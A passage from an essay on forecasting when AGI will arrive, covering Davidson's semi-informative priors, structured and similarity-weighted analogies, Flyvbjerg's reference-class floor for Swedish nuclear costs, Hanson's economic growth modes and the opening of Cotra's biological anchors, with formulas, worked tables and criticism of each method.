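The forecaster also chooses the year from which to start counting failures. The obvious choice is 1956, but Davidson also considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer with the processing power of a human brain. One could even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If all those years count equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2%. But technology barely changed in most of them. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the chance was 3.1%.

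Last, the forecaster has to define a trial. The simplest choice is a calendar year, and the alternatives count researchers or computing power.

With one virtual success, the formulas are short. Write ftp for the first-trial probability. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/ftp + n)

and the chance of no success in the next m years is

(1/ftp + n − 1) / (1/ftp + n + m − 1)

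The second formula comes from multiplying the yearly chances of failure together, and nearly everything cancels, as in the calculation with Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failed years so far and 16 to go, the chance of failure in all 16 remaining years is 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 4.2%.

If we redo this from the end of 2026, with 70 failed years and ten to go, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 369/379, or 97.4%, so the chance of AGI by then has fallen to 2.6%. This is strange, given how much AI advanced in those six years. Most of the fall comes from the deadline getting closer, since the annual chance only fell from 1/364 to 1/370. But nothing in the calculation could have raised the estimate. The person in isolation has been told "not yet" six more times and has heard nothing about, for instance, the doubling every seven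 months in the length of research-like tasks that Sarma and colleagues cite.

On these inputs AGI doesn't reach even odds until 2395.

Under this formula, a long run of failures greatly lowers the chance of success only for someone who started out optimistic. If the first-trial probability is 1/2, seventy years of failure reduce the annual chance to 1/72, but if it is 1/1000, they reduce it only to 1/1070. This weakens the popular sceptical argument that success must be far off because people have tried and failed for so long. Anyone who uses this model and gets a very low probability for 2036 must have started with a very low one in 1956. Davidson concludes that the failures alone can't justify a probability much below 5%.

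### Where 1/300 comes from

The forecast depends heavily on the first-trial probability. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it, and calls all the arguments he drew from them fairly weak.

Davidson considers the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists eleven examples, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the examples. His conservative estimate, which allows for this, is a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, equivalent to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance in the first fifty years, equivalent to about 1/50. He thinks a first-trial probability under 1/3000 would be too dismissive of a field with this much talent and money.

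We can check the method against another class. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society, and the same model could apply to each. If the first-trial probability were high, several would be expected to arrive every decade, which doesn't happen. Davidson expected this group to produce fewer than one technology every 20 years, which keeps the first-trial probability below 1/100. A stricter version, with fewer than one every 40 years, keeps it below 1/300.

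Davidson then considered technological developments that transformed work and society. AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative developments in general, so their frequency sets an upper limit on its annual probability. Assuming that there have been two such developments, and that they are more likely in years of faster technological progress, the limit is 1/130. But two cases are very few, and he allows that there may have been no development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

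The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class has the best data, but Davidson trusts it least, because proving a theorem doesn't seem much like building AGI.

He combined the four by judgement and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The table shows the results of different choices, counting calendar years from 1956 and assuming one virtual success. The last two columns extend his formula to the end of 2026.

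| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | AGI by 2036, from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Ambitious technologies, optimistic | 12% | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | Technologies attempted in 2020, upper limit | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/130 | Transformative developments, upper limit | 7.7% | 4.8% | 2225 |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2265 |
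| 1/300 | Ambitious technologies, conservative | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |
| 1/3000 | Ambitious technologies, lower limit | 0.5% | 0.3% | 5095 |

Different interpretations of the class of ambitious technologies alone give results that span almost the whole range in the table. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the model, also warns that the choice of classes greatly affects the conclusions.

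Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested further classes, such as hard business problems and the time from a technology's conception to its realisation. They also proposed "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only the Moon flight has happened, after people had wished for it for millennia and worked on it with serious funding for about a decade. One could use that history to argue either that AGI will take an extremely long time or that it will come soon after people start spending serious money on it. Davidson tried to balance classes that favour high and low values, and he doesn't claim that his selection is the right one. The reference class problem remains, but the model makes it easy to see how each choice affects the forecast.

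### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years measure effort poorly because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore built a version in which each trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he thinks each 1% improvement in a technology represents a similar amount of real progress. Under that assumption and a standard economic model of research, each 1% increase in total effort has the same chance of producing AGI.

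To find the first-trial probability for this version, he assumed that the calendar-year figures would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI had grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year over two decades, so each calendar year of AI research contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

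In the version based on computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. A dollar bought about a hundred billion times as much computation in 2020 as in 1956, and OpenAI had spent roughly $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. To compare computation with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on a well-known image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he counted one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

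The forecast then depends on future spending. Davidson put the chance of AGI at 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and at 13% if it costs $100 billion. He averaged these with higher estimates based on biological anchors, which compare AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution, and arrived at 15%.

In both versions, rapid growth before 2036 raises the forecast because it adds more trials to the remaining years. If those years pass without AGI, the same growth means more failed trials. A forecaster updating the computing version today would have to count every big training run since GPT-3 as a long series of failures, however impressive the resulting models were.

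For his final estimate, Davidson weighted each version and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights because AGI had not arrived by 2020, giving less to versions that implied an earlier arrival.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
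| Initial weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Even in the high column, AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. Davidson also reported that the central estimate falls from 8% to 4.6% for people who were sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025. Since AGI did not arrive by then, 4.6% is now the more relevant figure.

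If we allow that AGI may be impossible, assuming a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Suppose we put 20% on impossibility and count each calendar year as a trial. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives only 5.9%. If AGI were possible and that easy, someone should have built it long ago, so the failures to date raise the probability that it is impossible from 20% to 67%. Davidson treats this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

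### Objections and replies

The model gives AGI the same underlying chance of arriving in 1957 as in 2027, which is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called this "obvious nonsense", arguing that the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter replied that invention often does resemble a lottery, since Edison tried thousands of plant materials before finding a filament that worked, and might have found it on an early attempt. The first commenter answered that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, but by Edison's time others had already made dozens of working bulbs and the first patent was about forty years old. The commenter concluded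 that a constant chance describes only the last short stretch before an invention succeeds.

The critic seems right about the history. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it makes little difference to the result. He tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success almost impossible in the early years and more likely later. He kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25%, as in the simple model. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because the hundred-year total stayed the same, so the probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s moved to later years, including some before 2036.

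Davidson's reply to the light-bulb argument works only if we have no idea how many achievements are still missing. In Davidson's own example, we know that exactly three independent ones remain and that each has resisted 64 years of work. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8%. Someone who thought that only one was left, and that researchers were close to it, would give a far higher figure. The light-bulb argument is therefore a stronger objection than Davidson's reply suggests. In 1870 the most useful thing to know about electric lighting was how well the existing bulbs worked, and his model leaves out the corresponding facts about AI.

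Davidson lists this among the model's weaknesses. He writes that for some people, evidence about how close we are to AGI is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought it should lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI systems were nowhere near matching people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. The same kind of evidence now favours a higher forecast, because AI systems do a growing share of research work. Someone who starts from 2.6% and adjusts for this could reasonably end up far above it, but the model doesn't help them decide how much to adjust.

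Another worry is that the method would make almost anything look possible, including the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the stone would get different inputs, because no serious scientific field is trying to make it, people already searched for it for centuries, and there is much better reason to think it impossible. The human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the forecaster's choice of inputs.

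One of the academic reviewers objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin never examined both get 50%, yet a cautious person might bet on them differently. The reviewer also doubted that the model covered everything that would change the chance of success, such as a government turning against AI research. Davidson accepted that a single number suits only some ways of making decisions, and that his result was one perspective among several. He had wanted to start with the simplest version.

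Robin Hanson also reviewed a draft. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout, so readers have to search for them. Davidson's published summary lists the main inputs, but the reasoning behind each reference class, which matters more than the formulas, is in separate supplementary documents.

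Nobody yet knows whether the method works in general. Davidson suggested testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but had not done so.

### When the base rate itself changes

The rate of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures comes from a period when people did nearly all the work. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some that researchers had failed to solve for decades. The old rate is almost certainly too low for problems that AI can now attempt.

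The new rate is harder to estimate. The old figure came from following a set of conjectures and counting how long they stayed open. A list of recent successes can't provide a rate, because it leaves out the conjectures on which AI made no progress. Estimating the new rate would require choosing a list of open problems in advance and counting how many are resolved each year. Even then, one year of data would be little evidence, and the rate might well change again before the next count.

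The error could be large, though. At 1 in 170 a year, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being solved within ten years. If AI made a solution ten times as likely each year, the chance would be about 45%. Flyvbjerg could use past railway projects to correct budgets for new ones because planners' errors had hardly changed, but someone using the old record to forecast mathematics in the 2030s couldn't rely on the same stability.

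In Davidson's model, it makes more sense to represent the new rate as more trials per year from now on. Raising the first-trial probability instead would be a mistake, because that number describes the first year of research in 1956, when no AI could help. Suppose AI makes each year of AI research from 2027 onward worth ten earlier years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ten years to the end of 2036 contain a hundred trials, and the chance of AGI by that date rises from 2.6% to 21%.

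The factor of ten is only an illustration, and success in mathematics is weak evidence for it. A computer can check a finished proof, sometimes within minutes, whereas AI researchers often have to wait for expensive training runs to find out whether an idea works. But the same doubt applies to the class that Davidson trusted most. Its median of 75 years comes from fields where people did the research and the technology being built could not speed up its own development. To correct for this, a forecaster needs to look at the details of the case to find out how much AI is accelerating AI research.

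## How can a forecast be drawn from a handful of analogues?

When only a few past cases resemble the current one, a forecaster can reason from them directly instead of estimating a rate for a whole class. People do this constantly, often carelessly. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials decided that the Welsh port of Milford Haven was the most comparable site and considered no others. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show whether it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

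Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, suspect that people usually stop searching once they find an analogue that supports the forecast they already favour. They designed a procedure, called structured analogies, that makes experts search more widely and doesn't let them make the final forecast themselves.

### Structured analogies

An administrator first writes a short, neutral description of the situation and recruits experts, ideally at least five, who probably know of similar situations. Each expert lists as many analogues as possible, without yet judging how similar they are. The expert then notes each analogue's similarities and differences, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. Finally, the administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the analogue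 the expert rated most similar.

For example, one expert who was asked how a hostile takeover bid in telecommunications would end listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank's buyer had succeeded at roughly the price first offered, so the rule predicted the same outcome for the telecoms bid.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, which they disguised so that experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery, and two countries close to war over a dam. Experts chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, and random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time. Those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and did better than unaided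 judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Their accuracy reached 60% when they thought of at least two analogues and had direct experience of the closest one.

The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, so its rough 95% range is 40% to 80%. Green and Armstrong also found it after dividing their results in several ways, which makes it easier to find a high figure by chance. The 46% is more reliable because it comes from 97 forecasts, but eight conflicts is still a small sample. Some of the conflicts were hard to forecast. For the telecoms bid, only one of twelve forecasts made with the method was right, and none of the eight made without it were.

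Experts seem to forecast better when they have several analogues. Those who thought of only one were right 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% for those who tried the method and could think of none. Those with two or more were right 56% of the time. One explanation is that the best of several analogues will usually be closer to the case being forecast than the only one that comes to mind. Another is that people who can list several know more about the subject. If so, the knowledge that helps must be of particular cases, since experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the others.

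The experts also made poor use of their own analogues. Green and Armstrong asked them for a personal forecast after they had filled in the form, and 22 of these forecasts contradicted the experts' own analogues. Those 22 were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same experts' analogues, was right 45% of the time. Seymour Fox had made the same mistake when he forecast how long Kahneman's textbook would take.

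### Weighting many cases by similarity

Taking only the closest analogue throws away everything the others could contribute. Similarity-based forecasting keeps them all but gives the closer ones more influence. The basic formula for such weighting is an average:

forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here y is the outcome of each past case and s is its similarity to the new one. Suppose a studio compares a new film with three old ones that earned $120 million, $60 million and $30 million, and rates their similarity at 6, 3 and 1. The forecast is (720 + 180 + 30)/10 = $93 million, whereas a plain average would give $70 million. If all the ratings are equal, the formula gives the average of a reference class, and if one rating is much larger than the rest, it gives roughly the outcome of that single analogue.

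*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) develops similarity-based forecasting and compares it with regression models, which predict an outcome from measured features of past cases. The similarity-based method forecast film revenues better than regression did. A second test used private-equity investments, where investors buy stakes in companies hoping to sell them at a profit. In that test, a whole reference class of similar deals worked better than a few deals the decision maker happened to know well.

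McKinsey Quarterly describes a private-equity group that first forecast the return on an investment by tracing the steps the investment would have to go through. The median expected return was about 50%. The group then filled in a table of similar investments, recording their average return and how their own compared in quality. The comparison made the original forecast look far too high.

Green and Armstrong, by contrast, found that using only an expert's closest analogue worked better than combining all of them. The closest analogue was right 46% of the time, against 39% or 40% for four rules that counted all the analogues or weighted them for similarity. The two results may not conflict. Revenues can be averaged, but there is no halfway point between a strike and a settlement, so a poor analogue can only add a vote for the wrong outcome. The arrival date of AGI is more like a revenue,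 which is some reason to prefer the weighted average when forecasting it.

Both methods depend on someone's opinion of what is similar. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) object that this allows people to pick the cases that come most easily to mind. They used a measurable rule instead. To forecast a company's sales growth, they might take every company in the past whose profit margin was within one percentage point of that company's, and use the spread of growth rates that followed as the forecast. They then checked the forecasts against actual growth. If the forecasts were right, about a tenth of companies should have ended up in the lowest tenth of their forecast distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on.

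With records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019, they could try many definitions of similarity and keep those that did best on this check. Matching firms by past profit margins worked particularly well. But fewer than half of the firms survived for ten years, so the ten-year growth rates describe only the survivors.

### An easier class as a minimum

Sometimes no past cases seem similar enough to average, but the forecaster can still get a minimum from a class of cases that ought to be easier. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations and storing the waste. Sweden wanted the nuclear industry to pay into a fund to cover it. Flyvbjerg replied that he couldn't help, because hardly anyone had decommissioned a reactor under normal circumstances.

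The official had noticed that his consultants gave the nuclear project a smaller risk of overrun than Flyvbjerg had found for roads and railways, even though people have been building those for generations. He proposed using the transport figures as a floor, assuming the true risk was higher. The government could start collecting money on that basis and raise the payments as it learned more.

The figures come from Flyvbjerg's June 2004 slides, reproduced in *Underlagsrapporter* (Menon, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2004), a volume of background papers for the government's inquiry. The estimate was 50 billion kronor, with a 90% chance of staying below 60 billion, a contingency of 20%. For the same 90% chance, Flyvbjerg's uplift for roads, the least risky of his transport classes, would have raised the figure to 72.5 billion kronor. The original range came from a simulation based on an expert panel's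 subjective risk judgments. *Cost overruns in Swedish transport projects* (2011) reports that reference class forecasting called for larger uplifts when researchers tried both approaches on Swedish transport.

The inquiry's final report (Finansieringsutredningen, 2004) proposes to the government, in general terms, that the state learn from descriptions of risk in other projects. This is a more modest endorsement than Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suggest when they write that the approach became national policy.

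Later data suggest that the transport figure was a valid minimum, but far below what the nuclear record implies. In 2019 the Swiss Energy Foundation, which had already called for a bigger safety margin, commissioned Flyvbjerg's consultancy to study 216 nuclear projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) reports that the median overrun was 67% and that a 90% chance of staying within budget required an uplift of 281%. On Sweden's estimate that would be about 190 billion kronor. The check is indirect, because 194 of the projects were new power stations and 22 were waste stores, and the study left out decommissioning.

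The same study shows that an obvious analogue can mislead. A deep repository for nuclear waste is in many ways a mine, yet the median deep mine had no cost overrun. The consultants found no significant difference in overruns between waste stores and power stations, but a clear one between nuclear projects and mines. This suggests that digging has little to do with why nuclear projects go over budget. But the study included only eleven stores for high-level waste, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them and power stations.

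The floor also relied on the assumption that decommissioning is riskier than building roads, and not everyone in Sweden agreed. In the same volume of background papers, the consultant Shankar Menon surveyed dismantling projects in nine countries and concluded that their costs were acceptable and fairly predictable. But the schedule slipped at one of his examples, a Belgian reprocessing plant. In 1987 its owners expected to finish dismantling it by 2002, and by 2004 they were planning for 2011. Still, Menon's survey shows that Flyvbjerg had closer analogues available than he remembered.

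A minimum for AGI could be set in a similar way, using only a reliable ranking of difficulty. By definition, AGI can't arrive before AI that can, say, manage a large construction project from start to finish. Good evidence that such AI is eight years away is therefore also good evidence that AGI is at least eight years away. A ranking based on intuition instead of the definition is much less reliable. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 25 years before ChatGPT made fluent conversation with a machine commonplace, though many people in 1960 would have thought conversation was easier.

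### How the choice of analogues decides the answer

Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to public alarm about global warming. They looked for earlier alarms by searching the literature and asking experts with different viewpoints. They kept the 26 cases in which scientists, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of catastrophe and people had called for strong action. They then coded each case for whether the forecast had proved accurate and whether government policy had done any good.

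In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked Green and Armstrong's general approach but disputed their coding of two cases he knew well. They gave the fear that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer a −1 for accuracy, meaning the effect went in the opposite direction from the forecast. Gelman pointed out that this implies radon saves lives, which few experts believe. They also gave a −1 to the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, but he thought the consensus was that wiring has no effect, which should have scored 0.

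Gelman also doubted that the cases were comparable. Radon may cause several thousand cancers a year in the United States, but the harm has a clear upper limit, whereas the warnings about climate include flooded countries and ruined cities. He was willing to learn about large risks from small ones, provided that the forecaster explicitly modeled the extrapolation.

A commenter on Gelman's post noticed a more basic problem. Green and Armstrong had coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate. When every analogue has the same outcome, the similarity ratings cannot affect the forecast, because any weighted average of identical values is that value. The wording of the request may have contributed to the one-sided list, since people asked to recall "alarms" may think first of false ones.

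The same thing can easily happen with AI. A list of overhyped technologies will make AGI look distant, and a list of successful crash programmes will make it look close. Asking people who disagree to nominate cases is a sensible precaution, but Green and Armstrong had done that. It would also help if the outcomes were coded by someone who doesn't know the purpose of the exercise.

### A worked example for AGI

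Suppose a forecaster treats the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as AI's first convincing demonstration and asks how long other technologies took to get from a comparable moment to a major goal. The dates below are real, but the similarity ratings are invented for illustration.

| Analogue | From | To | Years | Similarity (invented) | Date implied for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Discovery, 1938 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 7 | 8 | 2029 |
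| Aviation | First powered flight, 1903 | Transatlantic passenger service, 1939 | 36 | 5 | 2058 |
| Rocketry | First liquid-fuelled rocket, 1926 | Moon landing, 1969 | 43 | 4 | 2065 |
| Genetics | Structure of DNA, 1953 | Human genome sequence, 2003 | 50 | 3 | 2072 |

The weighted average is (8 × 7 + 5 × 36 + 4 × 43 + 3 × 50)/20 = 27.9 years, which gives a forecast of 2050. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecaster would use only fission and get 2029. The next table shows what happens when the forecaster changes one thing at a time.

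| Change | Weighted average | Closest analogue only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 2029 |
| Rate fission 4 instead of 8 | 2055 | 2058 |
| Drop fission | 2064 | 2058 |
| Drop genetics | 2046 | 2029 |
| Start the clock in 2012 | 2040 | 2019 |

Halving fission's similarity rating moves the average by five years and the closest-analogue forecast by 29, because aviation then becomes the closest analogue. Dropping fission moves the average by 14 years. Either choice would be hard to prove wrong. Governments and companies are spending enormous sums on AI, as happened with fission, but the physicists of 1942 had a much clearer idea of what they needed to build. A forecaster could also count from 2012, when a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Every forecast date would then be ten years earlier, and the one based on fission would already have passed.

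All four technologies also reached their goal, which nuclear fusion has yet to do. Researchers first produced a controlled fusion reaction in a laboratory in 1958, and 68 years later no fusion plant sells electricity. If the forecaster adds fusion with a rating of 5 and treats 68 years as the minimum time it could take, the average moves from 2050 to 2058 or later.

An average also hides how little the cases agree. If we treat each analogue's share of the total rating as a probability, there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2029, no chance from 2030 to 2057, and certainty by 2072. That distribution is implausible, and the average date, 2050, falls in the gap, where no analogue puts it. Hundreds of cases would fill in the gaps, but with only four the forecaster has to smooth them over by judgement. Reporting the whole range from 2029 to 2072 is more honest than reporting the average.

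### Untested on distant technologies

The evidence for these methods comes from forecasts about conflicts, investments, films and company sales, the longest of which are Theising and colleagues' forecasts of ten-year growth rates. Green and Armstrong also cite an older experiment that did test forecasts of timing, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar tasks and explained how they related to this one were less optimistic and about twice as likely to finish on time. Unlike forecasts of advanced AI, these predictions could draw on many past assignments and be checked within weeks.

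RePEc, a bibliography of economics research, lists later work that applies structured analogies to long-term economic forecasting. The time scale of those forecasts is closer to that of AGI, but new figures for the same economic quantity come out every year, while a technology arrives only once.

Testing the methods on technologies that took decades is also difficult because both the researchers and the experts already know how the old cases turned out. Green and Armstrong dealt with this by disguising the conflicts they used and discarding eight answers from experts who recognised them anyway. The aeroplane or the atomic bomb would be hard to disguise in a description detailed enough for comparison. Researchers could instead use obscure inventions, or they could record analogues now for dozens of technologies that don't yet exist and wait decades for the results.

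## What have analogies with economic growth, the brain and earlier technologies predicted?

People have long used analogies to forecast AI, although nobody has tested such analogies on technologies that took decades to arrive. Robin Hanson compares the arrival of AI with the beginnings of farming and industry. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the computation needed to train AI with the computation that brains perform. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. These comparisons all suggest dates in the second half of this century, but for different events.

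### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson works from estimates of the world's economic output over the past two million years. For most of that time the estimates depend on population, because people lived close to subsistence and extra output mostly fed more people. He found that the record fits a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. He gives these approximate figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008):

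| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

If another transition followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by another 60 to 250 times. Hanson concludes that the economy would soon double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. His shorter times make more sense with the model he preferred in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). In that model, industry's own doubling time is about six years, and the world economy does not yet grow that fast.

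Hanson estimates when the next mode will begin by counting doublings instead of years. Industry has already lasted for more doublings than foraging or farming did, so the next transition is overdue if every mode lasts for a similar number. He also considers a longer precedent, the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry lasts for as many doublings, the next mode should begin by around 2075.

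These figures don't concern AI, so Hanson uses a separate argument to connect them to it. He reasons that improving one sector could not speed up the whole economy so much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. Wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most mental work would affect nearly everything. Companies could build them much faster than people can raise and educate a child, and the machines' cost would fall along with the price of computing.

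### How precise can three cases be?

The 1998 paper, in its revised version of May 2000, shows how much the forecast depends on the model. Hanson first tried simply adding the modes together, as though the old and new economies grew side by side without affecting each other. He then tried a formula that lets them interact:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are what the old and new modes would produce, and a controls how suddenly one replaces the other. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry.

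Hanson then used each past transition as a sample of what the next might be like.

| Model | What stays similar between modes | Sample dates for the next mode | Sample doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Growth in total output | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | 18 days, 5 weeks, 1 year, 4 years |
| Interacting modes | Growth in total output | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3, 2.1, 2.3 weeks |
| Interacting modes | Growth of the mode's own output while it dominates | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3, 2.1, 2.3 weeks |

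Hanson preferred the interacting model, whose doubling times agree closely, and he called the result remarkably precise. Yudkowsky objects to this precision. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes his complaint that nobody should be able to say that the next mode's doubling time will be between a month and a year. He writes that an outside viewer who relies entirely on one reference class "claims to know too much".

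*Model Combination and Adjustment* also reports Hanson's reply that he was not claiming to have found the one true analogy. He prefers well-tested concepts, and economists have plenty of experience with growth rates. This is a fair defence of looking at economic history, but it doesn't answer the complaint about precision. Three growth modes provide only two transitions. Hanson gets a third ratio by comparing the growth of foragers' output with the growth of animal brains, which is a different quantity, so the close agreement could easily be luck.

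Hanson's estimates changed considerably. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), dated 1 June, he used a model of investment to estimate that very fast growth would start in about a century and a half. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he announced his analysis of growth modes, which suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

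Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict twentieth-century growth. The plain sum predicted a 35-fold increase in output, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The interacting model predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was almost exactly the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. This limits its use for predicting when AGI will arrive.

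Someone can even accept his data and reach a very different date. Epoch AI reviewed a forecast built on Hanson's modes that gives AI only an 8% chance of transforming the economy by 2050 and 21% by 2100. In its simpler version, the forecast assumes that a mode has the same unknown chance of ending during each doubling, however long it has already lasted. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6 in Hanson's preferred model, and industry has lasted about ten, for a total of 26.5. With two transitions in that record and a standard choice of starting assumptions, the chance that industry lasts at least m more doublings is

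(26.5 / (26.5 + m))²

The chance that the current growth mode ends within two doublings is then about 14%, and it reaches 50% only after eleven doublings, or 165 years at 15 years each. Hanson's claim that a change is "overdue" assumes that modes have a typical length, but two completed modes are too few to show whether they do.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out in *a note on historical economic growth* that the record could reflect continuous acceleration rather than a series of distinct growth modes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for such acceleration, in which more people have more ideas and better technology then supports more people. If growth keeps speeding up in proportion to size, however, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and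 got Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before then, as richer families had fewer children. AI might restore the old acceleration by supplying ideas without more people, but the theory doesn't predict when AI will be able to do so.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's forecast starts from the number of arithmetic operations needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI may arrive earlier or later than AGI. Nobody knew how much computation this training would take, so she used biology to suggest some possibilities, which she called anchors.

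The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years. The highest anchor is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, since evolution also had to produce the brain's design. The anchors in between estimate the computation needed to train an artificial neural network that is comparable in size to the human brain, or whose count of adjustable numbers roughly matches the amount of information in the human genome. These estimates depend on how much work the network has to do for each piece of feedback during training. According to Epoch AI, the anchors range from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

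Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement to get a probability for each amount. She then estimated when a developer could afford it, using three trends: how much companies would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Multiplying the three gives what forecasters call effective compute. If it grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

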